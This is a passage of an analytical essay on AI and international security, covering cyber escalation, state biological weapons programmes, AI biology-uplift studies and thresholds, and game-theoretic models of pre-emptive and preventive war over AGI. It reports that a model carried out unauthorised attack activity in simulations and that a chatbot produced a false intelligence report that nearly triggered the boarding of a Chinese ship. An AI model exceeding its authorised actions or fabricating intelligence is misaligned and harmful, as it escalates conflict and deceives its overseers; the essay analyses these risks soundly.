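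Escalation has also been rare. Borghard and Lonergan offered several reasons in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A state may not have a suitable capability ready when it wants to retaliate, since preparing one takes time. The effects of cyberattacks are uncertain and often modest, and an attack may end access that the state would rather keep for spying. A government that has suffered only limited damage has little reason to respond with conventional military force.

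These studies are strong evidence that cyberattacks alone do not win wars. They are weaker evidence about a disabling first strike, because no state has attempted one against a nuclear power. Victims of limited attacks have usually limited their responses, but a government that lost its command networks might think a missile attack was coming. A cyberattack can also be useful without deciding a war. In CSIS's Red Kraken exercise, simulated attacks on American ports gained China only days, but that could matter if its forces were already moving on Taiwan.

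### Whether the findings apply to AI-run operations

All this research concerns operations planned and largely carried out by people. Whether it also applies to AI-enabled operations depends on why states held back. Better AI could remove the limit if they lacked the means to do more, but it should make less difference if they saw little political benefit in doing more or feared retaliation.

Several of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons concern what states are able to do, and AI weakens those reasons. A model that can take over an unfamiliar network in 15 hours could shorten the preparation that has made quick retaliation difficult. It might also have helped the Ukrainian and Russian hackers keep up with the fighting. Coercion could become easier too. A state that knows of only one secret flaw loses it by revealing it, but if its AI kept finding new ones, it could use the first to prove that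 its threat is serious and still have others in reserve. This would change the situation Borghard and Lonergan described, provided the target's own AI did not repair the flaws just as quickly.

Political limits are harder to remove. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations but is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals. A government that spies for information may spy more. A disabling strike would still expose the attacker to nuclear retaliation, and it would still use up many capabilities at once, since the victim would search every network for the flaws it exploited. AI therefore weakens the case against such a strike on a rival with secure nuclear forces less than it weakens the claim that cyber operations are slow and weak.

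The research on escalation also assumes that leaders decide how far an operation goes. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An agent that spread beyond its assigned target could look to a rival like a much larger attack, and the rival would have to respond before anyone could establish that the spread was a mistake. Past restraint by human operators is poor evidence about this danger.

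Forecasts in this field have also proved unreliable. The RAND study *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) described the precise capabilities and timeline of AI-enabled cyber operations as unknown. About a year later, two models completed AISI's hardest cyber range, though its builders had expected none to succeed that year. A government choosing how long to keep a cyber capability has to estimate P while both attackers and repairers may improve faster than either expects.

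## Biological weapons: what a state could gain from using them first

A government with a cyber weapon may want to use it before the target fixes the flaw it exploits. Governments with biological weapons face less of this pressure, because a target cannot quickly make its whole population immune. Several governments have built biological weapons, but none has openly used them in a war since Japan spread disease in China during the Second World War.

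### Why first use has looked unattractive

The effects of a biological attack are slower and harder to predict than those of a nuclear explosion, which destroys its target at once and does damage that physicists can calculate. A biological attack takes days or longer to work, and the result depends partly on the weather and on how quickly the victim's doctors respond. Generals also have little experience of such attacks. An army that relied on one to weaken the enemy before an offensive might find the enemy's troops still healthy.

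The victim can also defend itself, which is hardly possible against a nuclear explosion. Vaccines, drugs, masks and filtered buildings reduce the harm, especially if the government has warning. An attacker therefore needs surprise, which makes biological weapons poor tools for making threats. North Korea reportedly behaved more aggressively in the late 1960s because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would deter the United States. The Americans did not know about these weapons and reacted forcefully.

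Disease may also spread back to the attacker's own people. James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, lists this among the practical obstacles to states using biological weapons. Other obstacles he lists include arms control and mutual deterrence, which may also explain why armies did not use gas against each other in the main battles of the Second World War. A nuclear power that lost thousands of citizens to a deliberate epidemic could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

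The attacker would also lose standing. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, decades before the Biological Weapons Convention banned their possession. A state defending itself against invasion usually needs foreign help and would risk losing it, while a state that has already decided to overturn the existing order has less to lose.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all drew up plans to use biological weapons, against targets ranging from bases behind the front to cities and farmland. The strategist Thomas Schelling, by contrast, called such weapons ridiculous and thought nobody would want them even if an enemy had them.

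### When the calculation could change

Retaliation is the largest of these obstacles in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of working and would bring the attacker a gain of 40 if it did. The attacker would lose 10 from disease spreading back. There is also a 50 percent chance that the victim traces the attack and inflicts a loss of 100. The attacker's expected gain is 20 − 10 − 50, or −40, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

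| Situation | Chance of working | Loss from spread | Chance of being traced | Loss if traced | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10 | 50% | 100 | −40 |
| More reliable weapon | 90% | 10 | 50% | 100 | −24 |
| Attacker's population protected | 50% | 0 | 50% | 100 | −30 |
| Attack hard to trace | 50% | 10 | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| Protected and hard to trace | 50% | 0 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
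| Regime near defeat | 50% | 10 | 50% | 10 | 5 |

With these numbers, neither a better weapon nor a protected population is enough to make an attack worthwhile, because retaliation accounts for most of the expected loss. This changes if the attacker expects to stay hidden or has little left to lose.

It is hard to protect only one side from a biological weapon. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States tried to vaccinate soldiers and health workers against a disease that it feared Iraq might use. It reached more than 500,000 military personnel but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had planned for. A campaign large enough to protect a whole country would also be hard to hide, and could warn the rival of an attack. AI might shorten the eight to ten years that a new vaccine typically took at that time, but people would still have to be vaccinated. Fearon considers whether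 AGI could make a weapon that spares the user's own side, but suspects that human biology is too varied and complex for this to work well.

Deniability is a more realistic worry, since some attacks could pass for natural disease. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread disease about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and the authorities learned of it only years later, during the trial of the cult's leaders. But those attempts failed, and an attack that killed thousands would attract far more investigators.

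An anonymous attack also achieves less. A government that hides its role cannot demand concessions in return for stopping, although it could still weaken a rival's army or economy. In a crisis, the victim might retaliate on suspicion alone, perhaps against the wrong country. *Asia Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic*, an analysis published by the Nautilus Institute, warns that governments could mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, risking nuclear escalation. A third party might also stage an attack to start a war between two of its enemies.

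A regime near defeat is dangerous for a different reason, since the threat of punishment means little to leaders who already expect to lose power or their lives. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, whose commanders had authority to launch if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Israel and the United States didn't know about this until Iraqi officials revealed it in 1995, so it could not have deterred them. But it could have caused a disaster by accident if, for example, a cyberattack on Iraq's communications had convinced a commander that his government had fallen.

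Even for such a regime, the delay limits what a biological attack can achieve, because an epidemic that takes weeks to develop will not stop tanks already entering the capital. The motive would probably be revenge, or the hope of frightening the enemy into a truce.

### Racing in secret without planning to strike

Even if first use is unattractive, states still build biological weapons, partly because a government can't protect its people from a disease without studying it. Developing a vaccine requires much the same researchers, equipment and laboratories as the early stages of a weapons programme. This creates a security dilemma, which may be worse than with cyber weapons because governments are more reluctant to admit what they are doing.

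The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons. It does not ban research on dangerous organisms, and it allows states to produce them for protective or other peaceful purposes without defining what counts as protective. A government can therefore do much of the work of developing a weapon while claiming, perhaps sincerely, to be working on defence.

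The United States has also aroused suspicion this way. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small production facility and tested a munition based on a Soviet design. The agencies said the work was defensive and legal, but critics at home and abroad were less sure, particularly because it had been secret.

Inspectors could not settle the matter, because the Convention has no verification system. Negotiators spent years drafting one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials objected that inspections would be too weak to find a hidden programme but intrusive enough to expose commercial and military secrets. Both objections can be true, because a state can hide an illegal programme behind the same confidentiality rules that protect an honest company.

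Supporters of inspections reply that even a small chance of being caught would deter cheating if the weapons are of little use. Suppose a government values a secret programme at 5 and would lose 100 if inspectors exposed it. A 10 percent chance of detection would deter it, because the expected loss is 10. The same inspections would fail if the government valued the programme at 20, perhaps because it had no nuclear weapons. People who disagree about verification may therefore disagree partly about how much states want the weapons.

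Official US assessments indicate that some states still want biological weapons. A congressional watchdog reported in 2002 that the number of countries suspected of developing them had risen from four in 1972 to thirteen. The State Department's 2024 report on arms control compliance concluded that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, and raised concerns about China and Iran. These are US judgements about rival states, based largely on secret evidence, and the governments concerned deny them.

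### The American renunciation of 1969

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit itself to defensive research. He also extended the country's existing pledge not to use lethal chemical weapons first to cover incapacitating ones, and asked the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol.

In public, his administration said that biological weapons had unpredictable, uncontrollable effects and little military value. The United States also needed them less than other countries did, because it already had nuclear weapons, which could kill as many people and were more reliable. Biological weapons were cheap enough for much weaker states to build, so an American programme risked popularising a weapon that would mainly help America's enemies.

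Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, argues that Nixon's claim about the weapons' military value was misleading, because secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale. On this account, Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that a "poor man's atomic bomb" was not worth having. The review also notes that the United States faced intense criticism for using toxic herbicides during the Vietnam War. Giving up biological weapons may have been an easy way to answer some of that criticism.

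This was real restraint, and Nixon did not wait for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same. But the United States gave up a weapon it could replace with a better one. The decision is weak evidence of what a government would do if it had no nuclear weapons, or if it expected AI to make biological weapons more useful than they were in 1969.

### The Soviet programme

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union became the Convention's depositaries, the governments that formally look after the treaty. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet leaders then secretly broke it and expanded their research to develop a new generation of weapons. They hid much of the work inside an ostensibly civilian organisation.

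Ken Alibek, a deputy head of that organisation who defected to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme better. If Soviet leaders thought so too, this was a stag hunt that failed for lack of trust, and they were competing with an American programme that no longer existed. Without inspections, Washington could not convincingly show that it had ended the programme.

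Fear of American cheating is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A government that wanted only to keep up could have demanded inspections, which Moscow generally resisted. Moscow may also have seen an opportunity because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a secret programme gives a greater advantage when the other side has given up its own. The record does not show clearly which motive was stronger, and officials may have had different motives.

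A biological weapons programme can endanger a state's own population, and perhaps others, even if the state never decides to attack. The Soviet Union is not known to have used biological weapons in war, but in 1979 an accident at one of its military laboratories, in Sverdlovsk, caused an outbreak that killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

Western governments learned most about the Soviet programme from people who left it. The director of a major research institute defected to Britain in 1989, three years before Alibek defected. A programme that relied on AI might need fewer scientists, leaving fewer people who could reveal it.

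### What AI offers a state that already has experts

A government can hire trained scientists, build laboratories and work for years under military protection, whereas a novice needs to learn basic laboratory skills, obtain equipment and avoid arrest. AI would help a government mainly by saving its experts time or by replacing specialists it could not recruit.

The best experimental evidence concerns novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together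 represented the work of producing a virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they generally got further through the procedures. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

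The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the headline figures. So few participants finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its designers had expected completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The trial used models from mid-2025. Participants also did not face the added difficulty of obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

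We can learn little about a state from any of this. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggled partly because they could not recognise wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions. The models often gave incorrect technical advice, and participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. An experienced scientist would catch many of these errors and might gain more from the same model. But an expert already knows much of what the novices had to ask, so some of the help would be unnecessary. Finding out which effect is larger would require a trial with experts that measures time saved or problems solved instead of whether people can finish a basic procedure.

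Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk from AI models. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time.

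In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card for that model and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 between the same two thresholds in July and, "with some uncertainty", Mythos 5.1 in September.

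A model could fall short of CB-2 and still be very useful to a state. The threshold once referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' policies. In 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold to require that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, a change the company describes as a clarification. A government laboratory is an expert-backed team, and the help that Anthropic attributed to Mythos 5 in June seems close to what the older wording described.

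An earlier Anthropic threshold directly addressed states: whether a model could raise a "second-tier state-level bioweapons programme" to the level of a first-tier one, as quoted in a blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025). That is the right question for this subject, but it would be very hard to test. No company can run an experiment on a foreign weapons programme, and it has little idea what the programme's scientists already know.

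Outside checks are limited too. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026, and that the assessment depends heavily on human evaluators. Safeguards on a commercial model would also do little to stop a government that had built its own model, stolen one or removed the restrictions from one that anyone can download.

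Better scientific help from AI would not by itself make first use attractive. In the table above, raising the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent still leaves the attacker worse off than if it did nothing. AI could matter more by making a programme smaller and easier to hide, or by giving one side a vaccine before the other. A government that knows what AI can do for its own biologists may also assume that a rival's are using it to develop weapons, and start a programme as insurance.

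### Whether small groups or states are the larger danger

Fearon is "slightly less concerned" about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. He writes that if AGI let anyone make and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Such people may have no territory to defend and no fear of retaliation, so the restraints on states would not apply to them. He hopes that governments would then see a common interest in controlling the technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects the many peaceful uses of biology to make this difficult.

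*Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), treats threat as a combination of intention and capability. Small groups that want mass casualties have mostly lacked the capability to cause them, while states with the capability have mostly not intended to use it. AI adds to capability, so it should increase the danger from small groups more than the danger from states, if it can make up for the groups' lack of skill.

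Hong and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it could in 2025. Large-scale production and delivery are a further obstacle, and Fearon himself points out that authorities can detect them more easily. States have already overcome these obstacles. The Soviet Union did so while it was a depositary of the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibited its program.

The political climate adds to the concern about states. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, says the prospects for nuclear cooperation between the great powers are at an all-time low and those for biological cooperation are even worse. If governments cannot agree on inspections, each must guess what the others are doing, as Soviet scientists did after 1969.

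For the AI systems of 2026, state programmes are probably the larger danger, because a government can use help that would not be enough for a novice. Fearon worries more about other dangers, including laboratory accidents, than about deliberate use by a state, and his ranking becomes more convincing as AI takes over more of the skilled work. State programmes also contribute to those other dangers, because some of the most dangerous laboratories would belong to states, and scientists who leave government programmes take their knowledge with them.

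## Pre-emptive attack and preventive war

A government that fears a rival's weapon may attack before the rival can use it or finish it. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively when it expects the other side to become more dangerous later. In the invented example, State B would be pre-empting if it hit A's networks this afternoon after learning that A planned to shut down B's power grid tonight. If B bombed A's laboratory a year before A's system was ready, the attack would be preventive, even if A had no plan to use the system.

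A state launches a pre-emptive attack when its leaders think war is coming anyway and want to fight it on better terms. It starts a preventive war, which might never have happened otherwise, when its leaders would rather fight now than fight or give in later from a weaker position. Leaders usually have only hours or days to decide whether to pre-empt, but they may have months or years to decide on a preventive war. The extra time allows diplomats to look for an alternative and generals to plan the attack.

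International law treats pre-emptive and preventive attacks differently. The United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers think this right also covers defence against an attack that is clearly imminent. That standard goes back to a dispute between Britain and the United States over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. A preventive attack has little legal support unless the Security Council authorises it, so a government planning one has a reason to call it pre-emptive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 extended the word "pre-emptive" to cover action against threats whose time and place were uncertain.

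Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed a rival's data centre would find it hard to claim self-defence. Cyber weapons are harder to classify. Once a state has planted hostile software in a rival's power grid, an attack could be seconds away or might never come, and the rival cannot reliably tell which.

### The fear of surprise attack

Two states may attack each other even though neither wants a war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears that the other will, or because he thinks the other is afraid of him. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

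The basic calculation needs only three quantities. A state loses F if it strikes first, S if its rival strikes first and nothing if neither attacks. Both F and S include the damage from retaliation. If the state believes that its rival will attack with probability p, waiting costs it pS on average. It does better to strike when pS is greater than F, or

p > F / S.

If a state would lose 20 by striking first and 25 if its rival struck first, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 80 percent. If it would lose 100 from the rival's strike, the threshold falls to 20 percent. In the cyber war described earlier, State A would lose 40 by striking first and 60 if State B did, so its threshold is about 67 percent.

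The fear is reciprocal because each side's estimate of p depends on how frightened it thinks the other is. In the following example, either state loses 100 if the other strikes first. Each government knows how much it would lose by striking first, but knows only that its rival's loss from doing so would be between 10 and 60, with every value equally likely. There is also a 15 percent chance that the rival's leaders will attack whatever happens. Otherwise, they will attack only out of fear.

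A cautious government that sees a 15 percent chance of attack will strike if it would lose less than 15 units by doing so, and one cautious government in ten meets that condition. Its rival can work this out and raises its own estimate of the chance of attack to about 24 percent. More governments would strike at that level, which raises the estimate again.

| Step in the reasoning | Believed chance of attack | Share of cautious governments that would strike |
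|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | 24% | 27% |
| 3 | 38% | 56% |
| 4 | 63% | 100% |

If the initial chance were 5 percent, no cautious government would strike, because a first strike would mean a loss of at least 10. The estimate would therefore stay at 5 percent. In this example, a rise in suspicion from just under 10 percent to just over it would make both sides attack.

Secure second-strike forces make this spiral less likely because they make striking first almost as damaging to the attacker as being struck first. If striking first brought losses of between 80 and 100 instead of between 10 and 60, a 15 percent chance of attack would not frighten any state into launching a strike. An AI-enabled weapon adds most to the danger if it seems able to disable the other side's forces or command networks, because it then lowers F for its owner and raises S for its rival. Biological weapons have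 less of this effect because they act slowly and leave the enemy's missiles intact.

Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if Fearon is right to doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power. They also expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide. Several governments have given assurances that they will not hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them, and a weaker state that is falling behind might find doing so attractive.

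### Why a declining state may choose war

Preventive war is harder to explain than pre-emption because the attacker is not in immediate danger. War also destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that one obstacle to such a settlement is a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006 and showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other.

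A simple version has two periods. A declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and a war in the first period would settle who gets the prize in both. The declining state has a 0.9 chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 0.2 chance in the second. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

The declining state expects 2 × 0.9 − 0.1, or 1.7, from attacking now. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, the rising state expects 0.7 from a war (0.8 minus its costs), so it will concede no more than 0.3 to avoid one. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to the declining state, so it attacks.

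Both states would be better off if the rising state could guarantee its rival 0.75 in the second period. The declining state would then get 1.75 instead of 1.7, and the rising state would get 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it expects from a war. But once the second period arrives, the rising state has no reason to give up more than 0.3. Its rival expects this, so it would not believe a promise of 0.75.

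With p₁ as the declining state's chance of winning now, p₂ as its chance later and c as both sides' war costs added together, it attacks if

2p₁ − p₂ > 1 + c.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the left-hand side is 1.6, so war is worthwhile only if the combined costs are below 0.6. If its chance fell only to 0.8, the left-hand side would be 1.0, and war would not be worthwhile however low the costs. A slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden one because the declining state can get enough today to make up for what it will lose later.

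Nuclear retaliation would normally push the costs far above 0.6. A state whose main cities were destroyed in a dispute over an island would lose many times what the island was worth. The costs in the formula are relative to the prize, however, so the same damage counts for less when more is at stake. If the damage from a nuclear war were five times the value of the prize, c would be 5. If leaders decided that the prize was ten times as valuable, because a rival's AI threatened their country's survival, c would fall to 0.5 and war could be worthwhile under the formula. Even then they would need a 0.9 chance of winning, and it is hard to see what winning would mean against a rival that could still destroy their cities.

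In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why AI could make the commitment problem worse. They consider whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". A penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. American intentions could also change if a new president took office or the prospect of dominance tempted the current one. An adversary could therefore believe that an American promise was sincere and still not rely on it.

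The adversary may also doubt that there is anything to fear. Patell and Guest note that its leaders might not be certain that AI can give a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it to trample others. If they put the chances of these at 30, 50 and 40 percent, with each estimate assuming that the earlier conditions hold, the chance that all three hold is 6 percent. War is much harder to justify against a 6 percent danger than against a certain one.

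### How likely a preventive war over AI is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, applied this theory to AGI using three scenarios for how preventive pressures could lead to war. It found that war was unlikely, but more likely if a state was trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to stop a rival from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions. Instead of preventive war, it referred to preventive "attacks", a broader term that could include a raid or sabotage that never grew into a war.

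Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the revised paper's four main variables in his newsletter. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, they are:

- the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how effective different preventive strategies would be;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, either because there will be a war or because the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

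The two-period model covers most of these variables, but it treats the last one as fixed by assuming that the stronger state will exploit its strength. A government that expected its rival to leave it alone would have less reason to attack, even if it were falling behind quickly.

The model also suggests why a monopoly might be more dangerous to challenge than to acquire. A state with a monopoly on AGI is at its strongest now and will become weaker as its rival catches up. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a rival that is already at least as strong, without knowing whether the rival's project will work. To compare the two, the table uses invented chances and adds a weight, w, for how much the later period counts relative to the present. The condition for war becomes

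(1 + w)p₁ − wp₂ > 1 + c,

which is the earlier formula when w is 1. Setting w at 9 represents an advantage that would last much longer.

| Situation | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | w | War pays if combined costs are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a monopoly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | Never pays |
| Preserving a monopoly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Preventing a lasting monopoly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.1 |
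| Preserving a lasting monopoly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 3.5 |

Only the state with the monopoly has a reason to fight when the advantage is short-lived, but if the advantage would last, both states do, and there is almost no difference between them. Burdette and Demelash's ranking is therefore plausible, but it may matter less if leaders think the first state to get AGI will stay ahead permanently.

Clark quotes a finding that the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. Leaders would still have to believe that they could use force without escalating to a general war that would destroy them anyway. Meeting both conditions would take an unusual combination of pessimism about the future and optimism about the attack.

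Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AGI will transform the world may also make a preventive attack more likely. He does not think this risk is enough reason to stay silent, and there are good arguments against silence. Leaders who knew little about AI would be less prepared for its other dangers, and might learn about it suddenly in a crisis. Advisers can also explain that the technology is important without claiming that whoever gets it first will rule the world.

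Poor intelligence also makes a preventive attack harder to justify. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that information about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to start a war over, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A government that waits for clear evidence that its rival has succeeded may act too late, but if it attacks on weaker evidence, it may start a war over a project that was going to fail. Most leaders would probably put off attacking, although one who believed war was inevitable might see delay as the larger risk.

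The revised paper recommends making attacks more costly by spreading AI development across dispersed, well-protected data centres. In the model, this raises c and lowers the attacker's chance of success. However, a rival might see its opportunity closing and attack before the new sites were ready.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the possibility of attack more seriously. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue from these assumptions without trying to show that the advantage would be real. If the assumptions are correct, China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence and would have good reason to attack it. The paper calls such an attack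 "preemptive", but it would be preventive in the sense used here, since the United States would not be about to strike.

They identify three ways in which a state might race without risking an attack:

1. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but this contradicts the assumption that states are well informed.
2. It might keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide.
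3. Its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then victory is not assured for anyone.

Under the last of these exceptions, a state that is close behind has less reason to attack, because it hopes to win. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the race is close. A wide lead would let the leader take more care in its laboratories, but would also give the laggard more reason to bomb them.

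Nuclear retaliation is the obvious objection to this argument. Katzke and Futerman accept that a full-scale nuclear war would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the United States finish, but they argue that a rival might expect to keep the conflict limited by using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. China's official policy of not using nuclear weapons first would not rule out a conventional or cyber attack.

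The strength of this reply depends on how a rival weighs the risk that an attack would cause nuclear war against the danger of letting the project continue. If nuclear war and the other side's superintelligence would be equally disastrous, and an attack had a 10 percent chance of causing nuclear war but was certain to stop the project, attacking would make sense once the danger from the project was above 10 percent. If the attack had only a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, the threshold would rise to about 18 percent. Leaders who put the danger at 6 percent, as in the example based on Patell and Guest, would not attack in either case. Leaders who were sure that superintelligence was coming and would be decisive, and who saw a 40 percent chance that Washington would use it against them, would attack in both.

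Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is therefore convincing as a reply to people who are certain that superintelligence will be decisive. It says less about what governments will do, because most of them probably do not share that certainty. A limited attack would also have to do enough damage to remove the American lead without provoking the retaliation the attacker fears, and an attacker could not be confident of managing both. (The idea that the threat of such attacks could itself keep the peace, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, raises further problems.)

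Katzke and Futerman think that rational states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, as in a stag hunt, and would race only if they expected others to. If an American government announces that it intends to achieve lasting military superiority, other states are more likely to expect it to race. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 of a coalition of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the West's dominance after the Cold War. He may have meant to reassure democracies, but officials in Moscow or Beijing could easily read this as a reason to stop the project.

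### Reasons for doubt

Rendall and colleagues also think that an AI race could lead to war, but they give several reasons why a preventive attack might not happen. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency would leave them badly prepared for an AI system that escaped human control, but it might also keep them from starting a war. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Missiles could hit data centres, but the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like a harmless activity.

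They then consider why states might do it anyway. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly already undergoing an intelligence explosion.

The comparison with Cuba has limits. American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles, whose purpose was obvious, whereas a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. An intelligence explosion might be visible to almost nobody outside the company causing it. A rival could learn of it from a spy or from the sudden appearance of new technology, but by then the rival might have little time to act.

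A war over Taiwan is a more ordinary possibility. The island, which China claims as its territory, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. This could happen even if neither government believed in superintelligence. Chinese leaders might decide that waiting would weaken their position, and concern about chips could be one of several reasons. Such a war would be partly preventive, though it might be hard to tell how much AI had contributed.

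### A false alarm over a Chinese ship

Both kinds of attack depend on what leaders believe about a rival, and AI can give them false beliefs. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an incident from the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. An analyst used AI to produce an intelligence report that wrongly claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the report circulated throughout the US military.

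The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

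Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely and found the mistake. CNN could not determine what the cargo was. One of its sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

These accounts all rest on CNN's unnamed sources, and nobody has officially confirmed the story. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The story is plausible because four people described the preparations to CNN, but the claim about war is one source's opinion. Boarding a cargo ship is a serious act, but China could have responded with a protest or sanctions instead of force. The operation would have been preventive rather than pre-emptive, because nobody thought the ship was about to attack, and its supposed cargo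 would have mattered only once somebody had used it to build a weapon.

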